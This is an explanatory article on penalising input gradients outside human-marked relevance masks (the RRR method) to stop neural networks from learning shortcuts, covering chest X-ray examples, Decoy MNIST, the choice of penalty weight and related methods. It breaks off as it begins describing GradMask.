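# Penalising input gradients outside relevant regions when training neural networks

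## Shortcuts, input gradients and relevance masks

An input-gradient penalty is a term added to the loss, the quantity that a neural network is trained to minimise. It discourages the network from reacting to parts of the input that someone has marked as irrelevant, such as the corner of an X-ray or the scenery behind a bird. Researchers use it mainly to stop image classifiers from reaching high accuracy through cues unrelated to the task. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the best-known version, which later authors call RRR.

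### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on a standard benchmark but fails when conditions change. In the paper's toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons are in the other two. The network does well on new images of the same kind but drops to random guessing when the shapes move, because it has learned position and not shape. An ordinary test set could not expose this, because its images come from the same pool as the training images and position still predicts the label. Exposing the shortcut requires a distribution shift, meaning test data that differ from the training data, in this case in where the shapes are.

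*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives a real example from chest X-rays. The study used 158,323 images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Reports mentioned pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. The study measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate,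 without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

A separate network correctly identified the hospital system for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH test images. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut by changing how they sampled training patients. When both hospitals had a 5% pneumonia rate, the pneumonia network scored 0.739 on the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the score on the two hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. This is strong evidence that the shortcut, rather than some general difficulty with new hospitals, caused the drop in Indiana.

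The token was only part of the shortcut. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, about 36 of them on average were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. This count probably overstates how evenly the cue spreads, because the regions are cells in the network's last convolutional layer and each cell draws on a wide area of the image. Still, hiding the corner would leave many other cues to the hospital, which matters for any remedy that works by marking regions.

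The marker problem persists in newer architectures. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined the 144 attention heads of a vision transformer, the components that determine which image patches influence which others. One head concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals stamp text, in 62% of 200 chest X-rays, and retraining all layers on medical images barely changed that share. Yet when they disabled the head in a diagnostic classifier, only 5% of predictions changed, and no more often in the affected images than in the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components carry the same information. The same result could occur if the classifier made little use of the text, so the experiment does not show how much the marker influences the diagnosis. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*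 (2025) lists other documented shortcuts, including surgical skin markings in photographs of moles, chest drains in X-rays and the make of an MRI scanner.

### The input gradient

To penalise reliance on a region, one first needs a number for it. The input gradient is the derivative of a chosen model output with respect to each input value: it gives the rate at which the output moves when that value changes by a tiny amount. Take a model with two inputs, $x_1$ for how cloudy the lung looks and $x_2$ for how bright the marker is, and the score

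$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b.$$

The derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $w_1$ and $w_2$ for every image, so the input gradient is the weight vector $(w_1, w_2)$. If the weights are $(0.5, 2)$, a small change in the marker changes the score four times as much as an equal change in the lung.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the same linear case and extend it to deep networks. A deep network's score is not linear in the pixels, but a linear function approximates it near any given image, and the weights of that function are the input gradient at that image. Their saliency map shows the gradient's largest absolute value across the colour channels at each pixel. Computing the map takes a single backward pass.

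The approximation holds only for tiny changes around one image, and the gradient differs from image to image. Ross and colleagues also warn that the gradient can be too small to be informative far from the decision boundary. If a network already predicts a class with high confidence, a small change to any pixel may barely affect its output, even if that pixel contributed to the confidence.

### The relevance mask and the loss

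A relevance mask $M$ is an array the size of the input, with 1 where the evidence should come from and 0 elsewhere. For a chest X-ray it might be 1 over the lungs and 0 over the borders. The general loss is then

$$L(\theta) = \sum_n \ell\big(f(x_n), y_n\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_n \sum_d (1 - M_{nd}) \left(\frac{\partial s(x_n)}{\partial x_{nd}}\right)^2 .$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $n$ runs over training examples and $d$ over input values, $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss, and $s$ is whichever output the authors choose to differentiate. The factor $1 - M$ removes the relevant region from the sum, so the gradient penalty adds up squared gradients only where $M = 0$. Images without an annotation can take $M = 1$ everywhere, which switches the penalty off for them. (Ross and colleagues use the opposite convention and mark the irrelevant inputs with 1, as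 do several later papers.)

Penalising input gradients is one of a family of methods that Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, write as a prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times an explanation loss. In this formula, other kinds of saliency map can replace the input gradient. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) still uses the gradient, but penalises the largest masked gradient within a small neighbourhood of each image, so that the gradient stays small when the irrelevant pixels change slightly.

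The penalty weight $\lambda$ does more than it may seem to, and the two-feature model shows how. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ equally often. The marker matches it exactly, so $x_2 = y$, while the lung reading is the label plus independent noise of variance 1. With squared error as the classification loss and $b = 0$, the best weights without a penalty are $(0, 1)$: the marker alone gives a perfect score. Now mark $x_2$ as irrelevant. The average loss becomes

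$$(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2 + \lambda w_2^2 ,$$

and setting its derivatives to zero gives $w_1 = \lambda w_2$. In this example, then, $\lambda$ is exactly the ratio of the weight on the lung to the weight on the marker. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the weights are about $(0.08, 0.83)$, at $\lambda = 1$ they are $(0.33, 0.33)$, and at $\lambda = 10$ about $(0.48, 0.05)$. The penalty never forbids the marker; it makes the marker costly. Meanwhile the average squared error on the training data climbs from 0 to about 0.45, because the lung reading is noisier than the marker. A model that gives up a working shortcut will usually do worse wherever the shortcut still works.

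One could also try to increase gradients inside the relevant region. Ross and colleagues considered this but decided against it because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be, and it should be small far from the decision boundary anyway. In the linear model, if the sign of the score decides the class, weights of $(1, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$ classify every image identically, so there is no correct size to aim for. For irrelevant inputs, the target gradient is zero. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, similarly explain that many methods restrain only irrelevant features because saliency has no upper bound for relevant ones. They also note that a network can lower the penalty by becoming less sensitive to everything, including relevant pixels, which makes it smoother but not more selective.

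### Tangent propagation and double backpropagation

Loss functions have included derivatives with respect to the input since at least 1991, when Simard, Victorri and colleagues used them in *Tangent Prop*. They wanted a digit recogniser whose output would not change when a digit shifted or turned slightly. To handle rotation, their method rotates the image by a tiny angle, subtracts the original and divides by the angle, which gives a direction in image space called the tangent vector. Training then penalises the squared difference between the derivative of the output along that direction and a desired value, which is zero when the output should not change.

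The alternative at the time was to train on distorted copies of each example. On a small curve-fitting task, Simard and colleagues reached stable performance after 1,300 passes through the data with the derivative penalty, compared with 8,000 with extra training points around each example. They called the coefficient that weights the penalty "tremendously important", and it plays the same role as $\lambda$ does here. Tangent propagation becomes the masked gradient penalty if each chosen direction changes a single irrelevant pixel, with one direction for each pixel where $M = 0$, and the desired derivatives are zero.

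Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun dropped the choice of directions in 1992. Their method, double backpropagation, penalises sensitivity to the whole input. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, writes the loss for one example as

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \, \lVert \nabla_x \, \ell(f(x), y) \rVert_2^2 ,$$

where the second term is the sum of squared derivatives of the loss itself over all input values. The aim was better generalisation overall, with no view about which inputs ought to matter. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, spells out the link to RRR: mark every input as irrelevant, keep only the log-probability of the labelled class, and Drucker and LeCun's penalty comes back, apart from their use of a squared-error loss. What RRR added was the mask, and with it a way to tell the network which sensitivities are the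 wrong ones.

### Measuring behaviour and measuring explanations

Average accuracy can hide a shortcut, so many experiments report worst-group accuracy. The usual procedure sorts test examples into groups by label and by shortcut, and takes the accuracy of the group where the model does worst. Imagine 100 photographs of birds:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 60 | 60 | 100% |
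| Waterbirds on water | 30 | 30 | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Waterbirds on land | 4 | 2 | 50% |

The average accuracy is 96% and the worst-group accuracy is 50%. Gaps in practice are of similar size. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds onto land and water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images but got 60.0% in its worst group. Worst-group accuracy depends on somebody having named the right groups, so it doesn't measure reliance on shortcuts that nobody thought to list.

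Researchers commonly evaluate explanations with a localisation score, which measures how much of a saliency map falls inside the relevance mask. One such score is intersection over union (IoU). Computing it requires first converting the map to a set of pixels, for example by keeping the brightest ones. The IoU is then the number of pixels that this set and the mask share, divided by the number in either. If the set and the mask each contain four pixels and share two, they cover six pixels in total, so the IoU is $2/6$, or about 0.33.

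The same map can score much higher on a different localisation measure. Dembinsky and colleagues rely mostly on the share of total saliency that lies inside the mask. If the two shared pixels carry 0.4 of the saliency each and the two stray pixels 0.1 each, that share is 0.8. Localisation scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the papers use the same definition. IoU also depends on the cut-off for "brightest".

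### What each experiment has to decide

Anyone who trains with this loss has to make three choices: what to differentiate, where the mask comes from, and how to set $\lambda$.

The choice of which output to differentiate affects the penalty. Etmann lists the loss, the class probabilities and the logits (the raw scores before the network converts them into probabilities) as candidates. RRR differentiates log-probabilities. In the two-feature model with squared error, the derivative of the loss with respect to the marker is $2(f(x) - y)\,w_2$, which is zero for any example the model fits perfectly, even if the model relies heavily on the marker. The derivative of the score $f(x)$ is $w_2$, however well the model fits the example.

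Masks may come from experts who outline a tumour, from bounding boxes, or from a program that finds a known artefact. Heo and colleagues note that drawing masks by hand can be impractical, and that automation works best when the irrelevant feature is systematic or easy to recognise. A mask also relies on an assumption about where the shortcut is. In the pneumonia case, a mask over the lungs would exclude the metal token, but not any feature inside the lung region that also identified the hospital.

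Setting $\lambda$ is difficult because the usual method, tuning it on held-out validation data, fails if those data contain the same shortcut. A model that uses the shortcut then gets the best validation score. Ross recommends raising $\lambda$ until the two parts of the loss are roughly equal. Dembinsky and colleagues instead pick the value that does best on images with randomly assigned shortcuts. Research on robustness to groups takes a similar approach. For example, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) selects its settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The last two methods need examples in which the shortcut fails, and someone who had plenty of those could simply train on them.

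The results need to be assessed separately for whether the model generalises better when the shortcut stops predicting the label and whether its saliency map agrees more closely with what people marked as relevant. The latter agreement is called plausibility. It differs from fidelity, which is the agreement between an explanation and what actually drives the output. Because the penalty acts directly on the gradient map, training is expected to make the map more plausible, so this improvement is weak evidence that the classifier will perform well in a hospital outside its training data.

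## Decoy MNIST and the original gradient penalty

To find out whether a gradient penalty changes what a network relies on, Ross and colleagues built datasets with shortcuts of their own making. They knew where each shortcut was, so they could mask it exactly, and for two of the datasets they removed or scrambled it at test time. The RRR loss has three terms:

$$L(\theta) = \underbrace{-\sum_n \sum_k y_{nk} \log p_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} + \underbrace{\lambda \sum_n \sum_d \Big((1-M_{nd})\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} + \underbrace{\lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{regular}} .$$

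Here $p_{nk}$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$ for example $n$, and $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The "right answers" term is the usual cross-entropy, which is small when the correct class gets a high probability. The "right reasons" term is the gradient penalty, applied to the sum of the log-probabilities of all classes. The "regular" term is weight decay, which keeps the weights small. Its coefficient $\lambda_2$ was 0.0001 throughout.

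Ross and colleagues preferred a soft penalty with a separate mask for each example. Deleting the marked inputs would assume the mask is right, but human annotations are often imprecise. A single mask for the whole dataset would treat each feature as relevant everywhere or nowhere. Training on randomly altered copies of the irrelevant region would require someone to decide what alterations are sensible for each kind of data.

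### One training step

The loss already contains a derivative, so each training step needs more work than usual. For a batch of examples it runs as follows:

1. A forward pass computes the class probabilities, and from them the cross-entropy and the summed log-probabilities.
2. A backward pass carries the derivative of the summed log-probabilities from the output back to the pixels. The software keeps a record of this calculation so that it can differentiate the result later.
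3. The program multiplies the input gradient by $1 - M$, squares what is left, adds it up, multiplies by $\lambda$ and adds the other two terms. This gives a single number, the loss.
4. Another backward pass computes the derivative of that number with respect to every weight, and the optimiser adjusts the weights.

Etmann treats steps 1 and 2 as one network of twice the depth. Step 4 is then ordinary backpropagation through this network, first through the layers of the earlier backward pass and then through those of the forward pass.

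A network with one hidden unit shows what step 4 produces. Let the score be

$$s = v \,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b),$$

where the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes positive values through unchanged and turns negative values into zero. Mark $x_2$ as irrelevant and, to keep things simple, penalise the derivative of the score itself. When the unit is on, that derivative is $v w_2$ and the penalty is $\lambda v^2 w_2^2$. With $v = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$ the penalty is $4\lambda$, and its derivatives are $4\lambda$ with respect to $w_2$ and $8\lambda$ with respect to $v$. Gradient descent therefore shrinks both weights on the path from $x_2$ to the output, including $v$, which also carries the relevant input $x_1$. When the unit is off, the penalty and all its derivatives are zero.

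### What ReLU units do to the second derivative

A gradient penalty can train a ReLU network even though training with it involves second derivatives. The slope of a ReLU is either 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it does not exist. Etmann explains that the penalty still works because the network's input gradient is built from products of weights, and the units only determine which weights take part. As long as no unit switches, the gradient stays the same when the input changes, but it still changes with the weights, which is all that training needs.

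The biases do not appear in the products, so a penalty on the input gradient of a raw score gives them no gradient. In the one-unit example, a low enough $b$ would switch the unit off and remove the penalty, but the penalty's derivative with respect to $b$ is zero, so it never pushes $b$ down. RRR instead penalises the input gradients of log-probabilities, which are curved functions of the scores, so the biases do receive a gradient through the probabilities.

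The penalty also jumps whenever a unit switches, from 0 to $4\lambda$ in the example. Automatic differentiation does not account for these jumps. *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning* (2025) demonstrates this for derivatives with respect to both inputs and weights, which step 4 needs. Etmann argues that the jumps do little harm in practice, because training averages the penalty over a batch and many small jumps close together approximate a smooth slope. He demonstrated this with a tiny network fitted to a sine curve.

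There is evidence of more serious trouble in larger networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalised the whole input gradient of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to make it resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to fool it). With ReLUs, accuracy on ordinary images fell sharply and robustness barely improved. With GELUs, which are similar but smooth, the same method worked about as well as training on adversarial examples. The penalty covered every pixel and had to be strong, so the result may not apply to a mild penalty on a small region. Still, when RRR fails on a large ReLU network, the ReLUs could be the cause, as well as the mask.

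### The extra cost

Etmann counts the large linear operations in each layer because they take most of the computing time. For a network with $L$ layers, an ordinary training step takes $2L - 1$ of these operations, and a step with a penalty like RRR's takes $5L - 2$. The network that Ross and colleagues used has three layers, so a step takes 13 operations with the penalty and 5 without it. The ratio of penalised to ordinary operations approaches 2.5 for deep networks.

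Measured times are consistent with this. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues recorded 1.848 seconds per batch with their penalty and 0.749 without it on a large vision transformer, a ratio of about 2.5. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, reported slightly more than double the time per batch, and added that some software could not compute second derivatives for every operation. A faster approximation avoids differentiating twice by moving the input a small step and estimating the gradient's size from the change in the loss. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) reports that this ran about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for handwritten digits and about 50% faster on networks for small colour photographs.

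### What to differentiate

RRR differentiates the sum of all the log-probabilities. A two-class logistic model makes it easy to compare this choice with the alternatives. Let $z$ be the logit difference, the raw score of the correct class minus that of the other class, and let $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ be the probability of the correct class. Suppose the shortcut enters $z$ with weight 2. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to $z$ is $1 - p$, and the derivative of $\log(1-p)$ is $-p$. Their sum is $1 - 2p$, and multiplying by the weight gives RRR's masked gradient, $2(1 - 2p)$. The other rows of the table follow in the same way.

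| Quantity differentiated | Derivative with respect to the shortcut | Squared, at $p = 0.5$ | Squared, at $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both log-probabilities (RRR) | $2(1 - 2p)$ | 0 | 2.56 |
| Log-probability of the correct class | $2(1 - p)$ | 1 | 0.04 |
| Probability of the correct class | $2p(1 - p)$ | 0.25 | 0.0324 |
| Logit difference | $2$ | 4 | 4 |

The model relies on the shortcut equally in every cell, since the weight is always 2. Only the logit difference gives a penalty that reflects this.

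RRR's term vanishes when the model is undecided. The same happens with any number of classes. If $z_k$ is the logit of class $k$ and there are $K$ classes, then

$$\nabla_x \sum_k \log p_k = \sum_k (1 - K p_k)\, \nabla_x z_k ,$$

and every bracket is zero when all the probabilities equal $1/K$. Ross and Doshi-Velez call the quantity "certainty sensitivity", because it measures how quickly the prediction moves towards or away from complete uncertainty. A network can therefore reduce the term in two ways: by ignoring the shortcut or by hedging its predictions. The cross-entropy works against hedging as long as $\lambda$ is not too large.

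RRR's choice has an advantage when the network is confident. A network that has learned a perfect shortcut is confident and correct on nearly all its training images. At $p = 0.99$, the squared derivative is 3.84 for RRR and about 0.0004 for both the probability and the log-probability of the correct class. Penalties based on either of those two would nearly vanish on the images where the shortcut works best.

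There is limited experimental evidence for choosing between versions of the penalty. Ross and colleagues say that log-probabilities worked better than probabilities, and that summing over classes was comparable to using only the predicted class but slightly more stable. Ross and Doshi-Velez compared the sum with the log-probability of the correct class on photographs of house numbers, penalising gradients at every pixel. The correct-class version gave slightly better accuracy on adversarial images but was sometimes more sensitive to $\lambda$, while the summed version occasionally destabilised training. They wanted robustness to small changes anywhere in the image, so their results do not settle which version is better for a masked shortcut.

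In a linear model, penalising the logit difference reduces to something familiar. If $z = \sum_d w_d x_d + b$, the derivative with respect to input $d$ is $w_d$ for every image, and the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_n \sum_d (1 - M_{nd})\, w_d^2 = \lambda \sum_d n_d\, w_d^2 ,$$

where $n_d$ is the number of images in which input $d$ is marked as irrelevant. This is weight decay on the masked weights, stronger for inputs that are masked more often. The images themselves have dropped out. In a deep network the equivalence breaks down, because the gradient then depends on the image. GradMask, a later method for medical scans, uses a contrast between logits of this kind.

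### Why a single logit is not enough

Penalising the logit of one class on its own looks like a simpler version of the same idea, but it has a loophole. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_i + g}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + g}} = \frac{e^{g} e^{z_i}}{e^{g} \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

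However, the gradient of each logit changes from $\nabla z_i$ to $\nabla z_i + \nabla g$. Because $g$ can be any function, the gradient of a single logit can take any form without changing the model's predictions.

A network could use this freedom to bring the penalty to zero while still relying on a shortcut. Suppose a shortcut $x$ is positive in images of class A and negative in images of class B, with logits $z_A = 2x$ and $z_B = 0$, and suppose the penalty applies to the logit of the correct class. Now add $g(x) = -2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ to both logits, which takes only one extra hidden unit. In class A images, $z_A$ becomes $2x - 2x = 0$. In class B images, $g$ is zero, so $z_B$ stays at 0. The correct class's logit now has zero slope in every training image, so the penalty is zero, but $z_A - z_B$ is still $2x$ and the model uses the shortcut exactly as before.

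Srinivas and Fleuret prove that such changes are possible but don't show that training finds them. Still, these changes lower the penalty without affecting the cross-entropy, so nothing in the loss discourages them. RRR avoids the problem because $g$ cancels in the log-probabilities, as it does in logit differences.

### The toy colour experiment

Ross and colleagues used a small fully connected network with two hidden layers of 50 and 30 ReLUs in all their experiments. Their simplest dataset consists of $5 \times 5$ images whose pixels take one of four colours. In images of one class, the four corner pixels all match and the three pixels in the middle of the top row all differ. In images of the other class, neither is true. A network can therefore classify every image by either rule. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule each time the researchers restarted training.

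Masking out the corners made the network switch to the top row. The change was gradual, and the network used a mixture of both rules over a wide range of $\lambda$ and of the number of annotated images. Switching completely took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough when the researchers put some annotated images in every batch. These figures imply a dataset of about 20,000 images, so with randomly drawn batches of 256, roughly half the batches would contain none of the 50. Including annotated images in every batch can therefore make a small number of masks more effective.

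The evidence for the switch is weak because Ross and colleagues measured it by where the largest input gradients fell in 1,000 test images, and the penalty acts directly on those gradients. Accuracy could not reveal the switch because both rules work on the test images. A further experiment on how much training data the network needs gives better evidence. With everything except the corners marked as irrelevant, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training images, compared with almost 10,000 without a penalty. With only the corners marked as irrelevant, it did worse than the unpenalised network until the training set was large enough, which shows that the mask changed more than the saliency map. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder to learn because three different colours can occur in $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ ways, while four matching corners can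 occur in only 4.

### Decoy MNIST

MNIST is a standard dataset of handwritten digits, each a greyscale image of $28 \times 28$ pixels. To make Decoy MNIST, Ross and colleagues added a $4 \times 4$ grey square to a randomly chosen corner of each image. In the training images, the shade of the square is $255 - 25y$ for digit $y$, so a 0 has a white square (255) and a 9 has a nearly black one (30). In the test images, the shades are random. The relevance mask is 0 on the square and needs no manual labelling, because the program that draws the square can also generate the mask.

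| Training images | Penalty | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNIST | none | 98% | 96% (ordinary test images) |
| Decoy MNIST | none | 99.6% | 55% (random shades) |
| Decoy MNIST | RRR, squares masked | not stated | about 96% (random shades) |

The shortcut raises training accuracy slightly but cuts test accuracy by 41 percentage points when the network is trained without the penalty. Adding the penalty makes the network perform as well as one trained on images without the squares. These results are direct evidence of how the network behaves under a distribution shift, unlike the gradient maps in the colour experiment.

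A network that used only the squares would get about 10% of the test images right, so the unpenalised network, at 55%, was still using the digits too. Ross and colleagues attribute this to the shade code not being especially simple for a network to read and the digits not being especially complex. The task also suits the penalty because the shortcut occupies 16 of 784 pixels, the mask covers it perfectly, and the digits are easy to learn once the penalty discourages use of the shortcut.

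Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) later reproduced the result with a stronger, convolutional network in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*. They trained it on Decoy MNIST five times. Average test accuracy was 78.9% without a penalty and 98.8% with RRR, the same as on images without squares. On a version with pictures of clothing instead of digits, RRR raised average accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, compared with 89.1% on images without squares.

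Friedrich and colleagues also measured how much of each explanation fell on the squares. For input gradients, the share dropped from 23.1% to 0.0%, as expected, since the penalty acts on those gradients. With LIME, which hides parts of an image and fits a simple model to the changes in the output, the share only fell from 59.8% to 32.1%. Since test accuracy had recovered completely, the remaining 32.1% probably reflects LIME's coarse patches more than the network's behaviour. A clean gradient map alone would not have shown which explanation to believe.

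Other versions of the dataset vary in difficulty. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) describes one with squares in all four corners, which lowered test accuracy from 98.7% to 72.5%. A related method that also corrects explanations restored accuracy to within 1.7 points of the original with only 189 annotated images. Heo and colleagues built a harder version in which the decoy and the digit swap places at random.

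Ross and colleagues also compared input gradients with LIME on Decoy MNIST. When the unpenalised network misclassified a 7 as a 3, both methods highlighted the square. On a laptop, a LIME explanation took 1.54 seconds and an input gradient 0.000045 seconds. Explaining 60,000 training images once would therefore take about 26 hours with LIME and less than 3 seconds with input gradients. A training penalty needs new explanations at every step, so LIME is too slow to be practical for this purpose.

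### Iris-Cancer

For a test on tabular data, Ross and colleagues combined two well-known datasets. Each of the 100 rows joins four measurements of an iris flower to 30 measurements of a breast tumour, paired so that the flower's species and the tumour's type both match the label. The flower measurements serve as the shortcut, and the mask marks those four columns as irrelevant in every row.

The unpenalised network averaged 92% accuracy over 350 random train-test splits. When the researchers removed the flower measurements from the test rows, accuracy fell to 81% and varied more between splits. The penalised network's accuracy was almost the same with or without them. LIME did poorly in the examples shown, identifying only one important feature, a tumour measurement, although the drop in accuracy shows that the flower measurements mattered.

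This experiment shows that the penalty can work on data other than images, but not that it is necessary there. The shortcut is in the same four columns in every row, so deleting those columns before training would certainly remove it. The penalty is more useful where the irrelevant region moves from one example to the next, as the grey squares do.

### Choosing the penalty weight

Validation images held out from the Decoy MNIST training set would carry the same shade code, so they cannot be used to choose $\lambda$. Ross and colleagues instead matched the sizes of the "right answers" and "right reasons" terms, which gave $\lambda = 1000$ in most of their experiments. They reasoned that the two terms would then influence training about equally, steering it away from solutions that fit the labels but violate the mask. If $\lambda$ is much too large, the cross-entropy becomes negligible and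 the network does no better than guessing. This is expected with RRR, because a network that always gives every class the same probability has a penalty of exactly zero.

The rule doesn't specify when to compare the terms, and the choice greatly affects the result in the two-feature model from the previous section. The average loss there was $(1 - w_1 - w_2)^2 + w_1^2 + \lambda w_2^2$, with $w_1$ the weight on the lung and $w_2$ the weight on the marker. If the terms are compared after training, the classification loss equals the penalty at $\lambda = 0.5$. The weights are then $(0.25, 0.5)$, so the model still relies on the marker twice as much as on the lung. If they are compared before training, with both weights starting at 0.1, the classification loss is 0.65 and the squared marker weight is 0.01. The terms are then equal at $\lambda = 65$, and training with this value gives weights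 of about $(0.50, 0.01)$, so the model barely uses the marker. Ross and colleagues compared the terms at the start of training.

The evidence for the rule is a plot of test accuracy against $\lambda$, in which accuracy is highest where the loss terms start at similar sizes. Setting $\lambda$ ten times too high or too low made little difference. That tolerance is reassuring, but the plot relies on test data in which the shortcut no longer works, and someone with a real shortcut usually has no such data. The rule is therefore a heuristic that worked on small networks and artificial shortcuts. It also depends on the initial gradients, which vary with the network's design and weight initialisation, so there is no reason to expect the value 1000 to suit other models.

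### Find another explanation

Sometimes nobody can say in advance which inputs are irrelevant. For such cases Ross and colleagues propose a variant called "find another explanation", which builds its masks from the network's own gradients:

1. Train a network with no penalty, which means $M = 1$ everywhere.
2. Compute its input gradient for every training example. Set $M = 0$ wherever the gradient is at least 0.67 times as large as the largest one in that example. This usually marks 2–5% of the inputs.
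3. Train a new network with these masks, so that it has to pay for using what the previous one used.
4. Add the new network's largest gradients to the masks and repeat, until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing.

The result is a series of networks that may reach similar accuracy for different reasons. An expert then looks at their explanations and picks one.

On the toy colour dataset, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had nothing left to use, so its gradients were noisy and its accuracy was no better than chance. The researchers had to raise $\lambda$ from 1,000 to 1,000,000 to get this result. On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the 96% baseline without human annotation. On Iris-Cancer, later networks had lower training accuracy but higher accuracy on test rows without the flower measurements.

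The method worked less well on posts from two internet newsgroups, one about atheism and one about Christianity. The most influential words changed from network to network, but test accuracy was unstable. On Decoy MNIST, the last networks in the series sometimes went back to using the grey squares. A network penalised for using either the squares or the most informative strokes has to accept some increase in loss, and using the squares can again become the option that increases it least.

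It also matters whether the first network uses one cue or several. According to the original paper, unchanging explanations are a sign that the search has found every possible model. In his later thesis, Ross weakened this to "may have" and gave a counterexample in which points have two coordinates, both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either coordinate alone separates the classes, so there are two quite different perfect models. But a neural network tends to draw a diagonal boundary that uses both coordinates. Both gradients are then large, so the mask covers everything, and the next network gets a uniform penalty that does not steer it towards either coordinate.

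Ross's solution is to train several networks at the same time and penalise similarity between their gradients. For gradients $v$ and $w$ from two networks on the same example, the penalty is the squared cosine of the angle between them,

$$\frac{(v \cdot w)^2}{(v \cdot v)(w \cdot w) + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Two diagonal boundaries with gradients $(1, 1)$ give a penalty of 1. A diagonal and a vertical boundary, with gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, give 0.5. One vertical and one horizontal boundary, with gradients $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, give 0. In Ross's experiment, two networks trained this way did settle on the vertical and the horizontal boundary.

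Both versions still require human judgement. A network that relies on the grey squares and one that relies on the digits can both score well on ordinary validation data, so someone has to recognise which explanation is right. Judging a handful of trained networks may be easier than annotating thousands of images, but only if the explanations are clear enough to interpret.

### Limits that the authors acknowledge

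Ross and colleagues concede that input gradients can be hard to interpret when single inputs, such as pixels or the numbers that represent a word, mean little on their own. Masks are then hard to specify too. A person can easily mark a grey square as irrelevant, but no single set of pixels represents "the texture of the skin" in every photograph. Ross later called this one of the two main limits of gradient methods, because people cannot express abstract wishes in terms of input features.

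The other limit is that gradients are local. Ross observed a related failure on a simple two-dimensional problem with the penalty applied to every input. When the penalty was much larger than the cross-entropy, training found places, usually near the edge of the training data, where the network could have zero gradient. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) states the general objection that a network can satisfy a gradient penalty at the training points without behaving as intended anywhere else. There was no visible sign of this on Decoy MNIST, where accuracy recovered even though the shades in the test images were random.

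## Tumour scans and chest X-rays with expert masks

Radiologists already outline tumours and organs in many scans. These outlines, stored as pixel-by-pixel segmentation masks, can serve directly as the relevance mask $M$. Unlike the shortcut in Decoy MNIST, the shortcut in a medical scan is not planted deliberately, so its exact location is unknown.

### GradMask

Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, penalise input gradients outside the lesion when a network classifies a scan as healthy or diseased. Their concern was small datasets, in which a network can fit the peculiarities of a scanner or hospital because too few examples contradict them. If $s_1$ is the output for the diseased class and $s_0$ the output for the healthy class, their two losses for one image are

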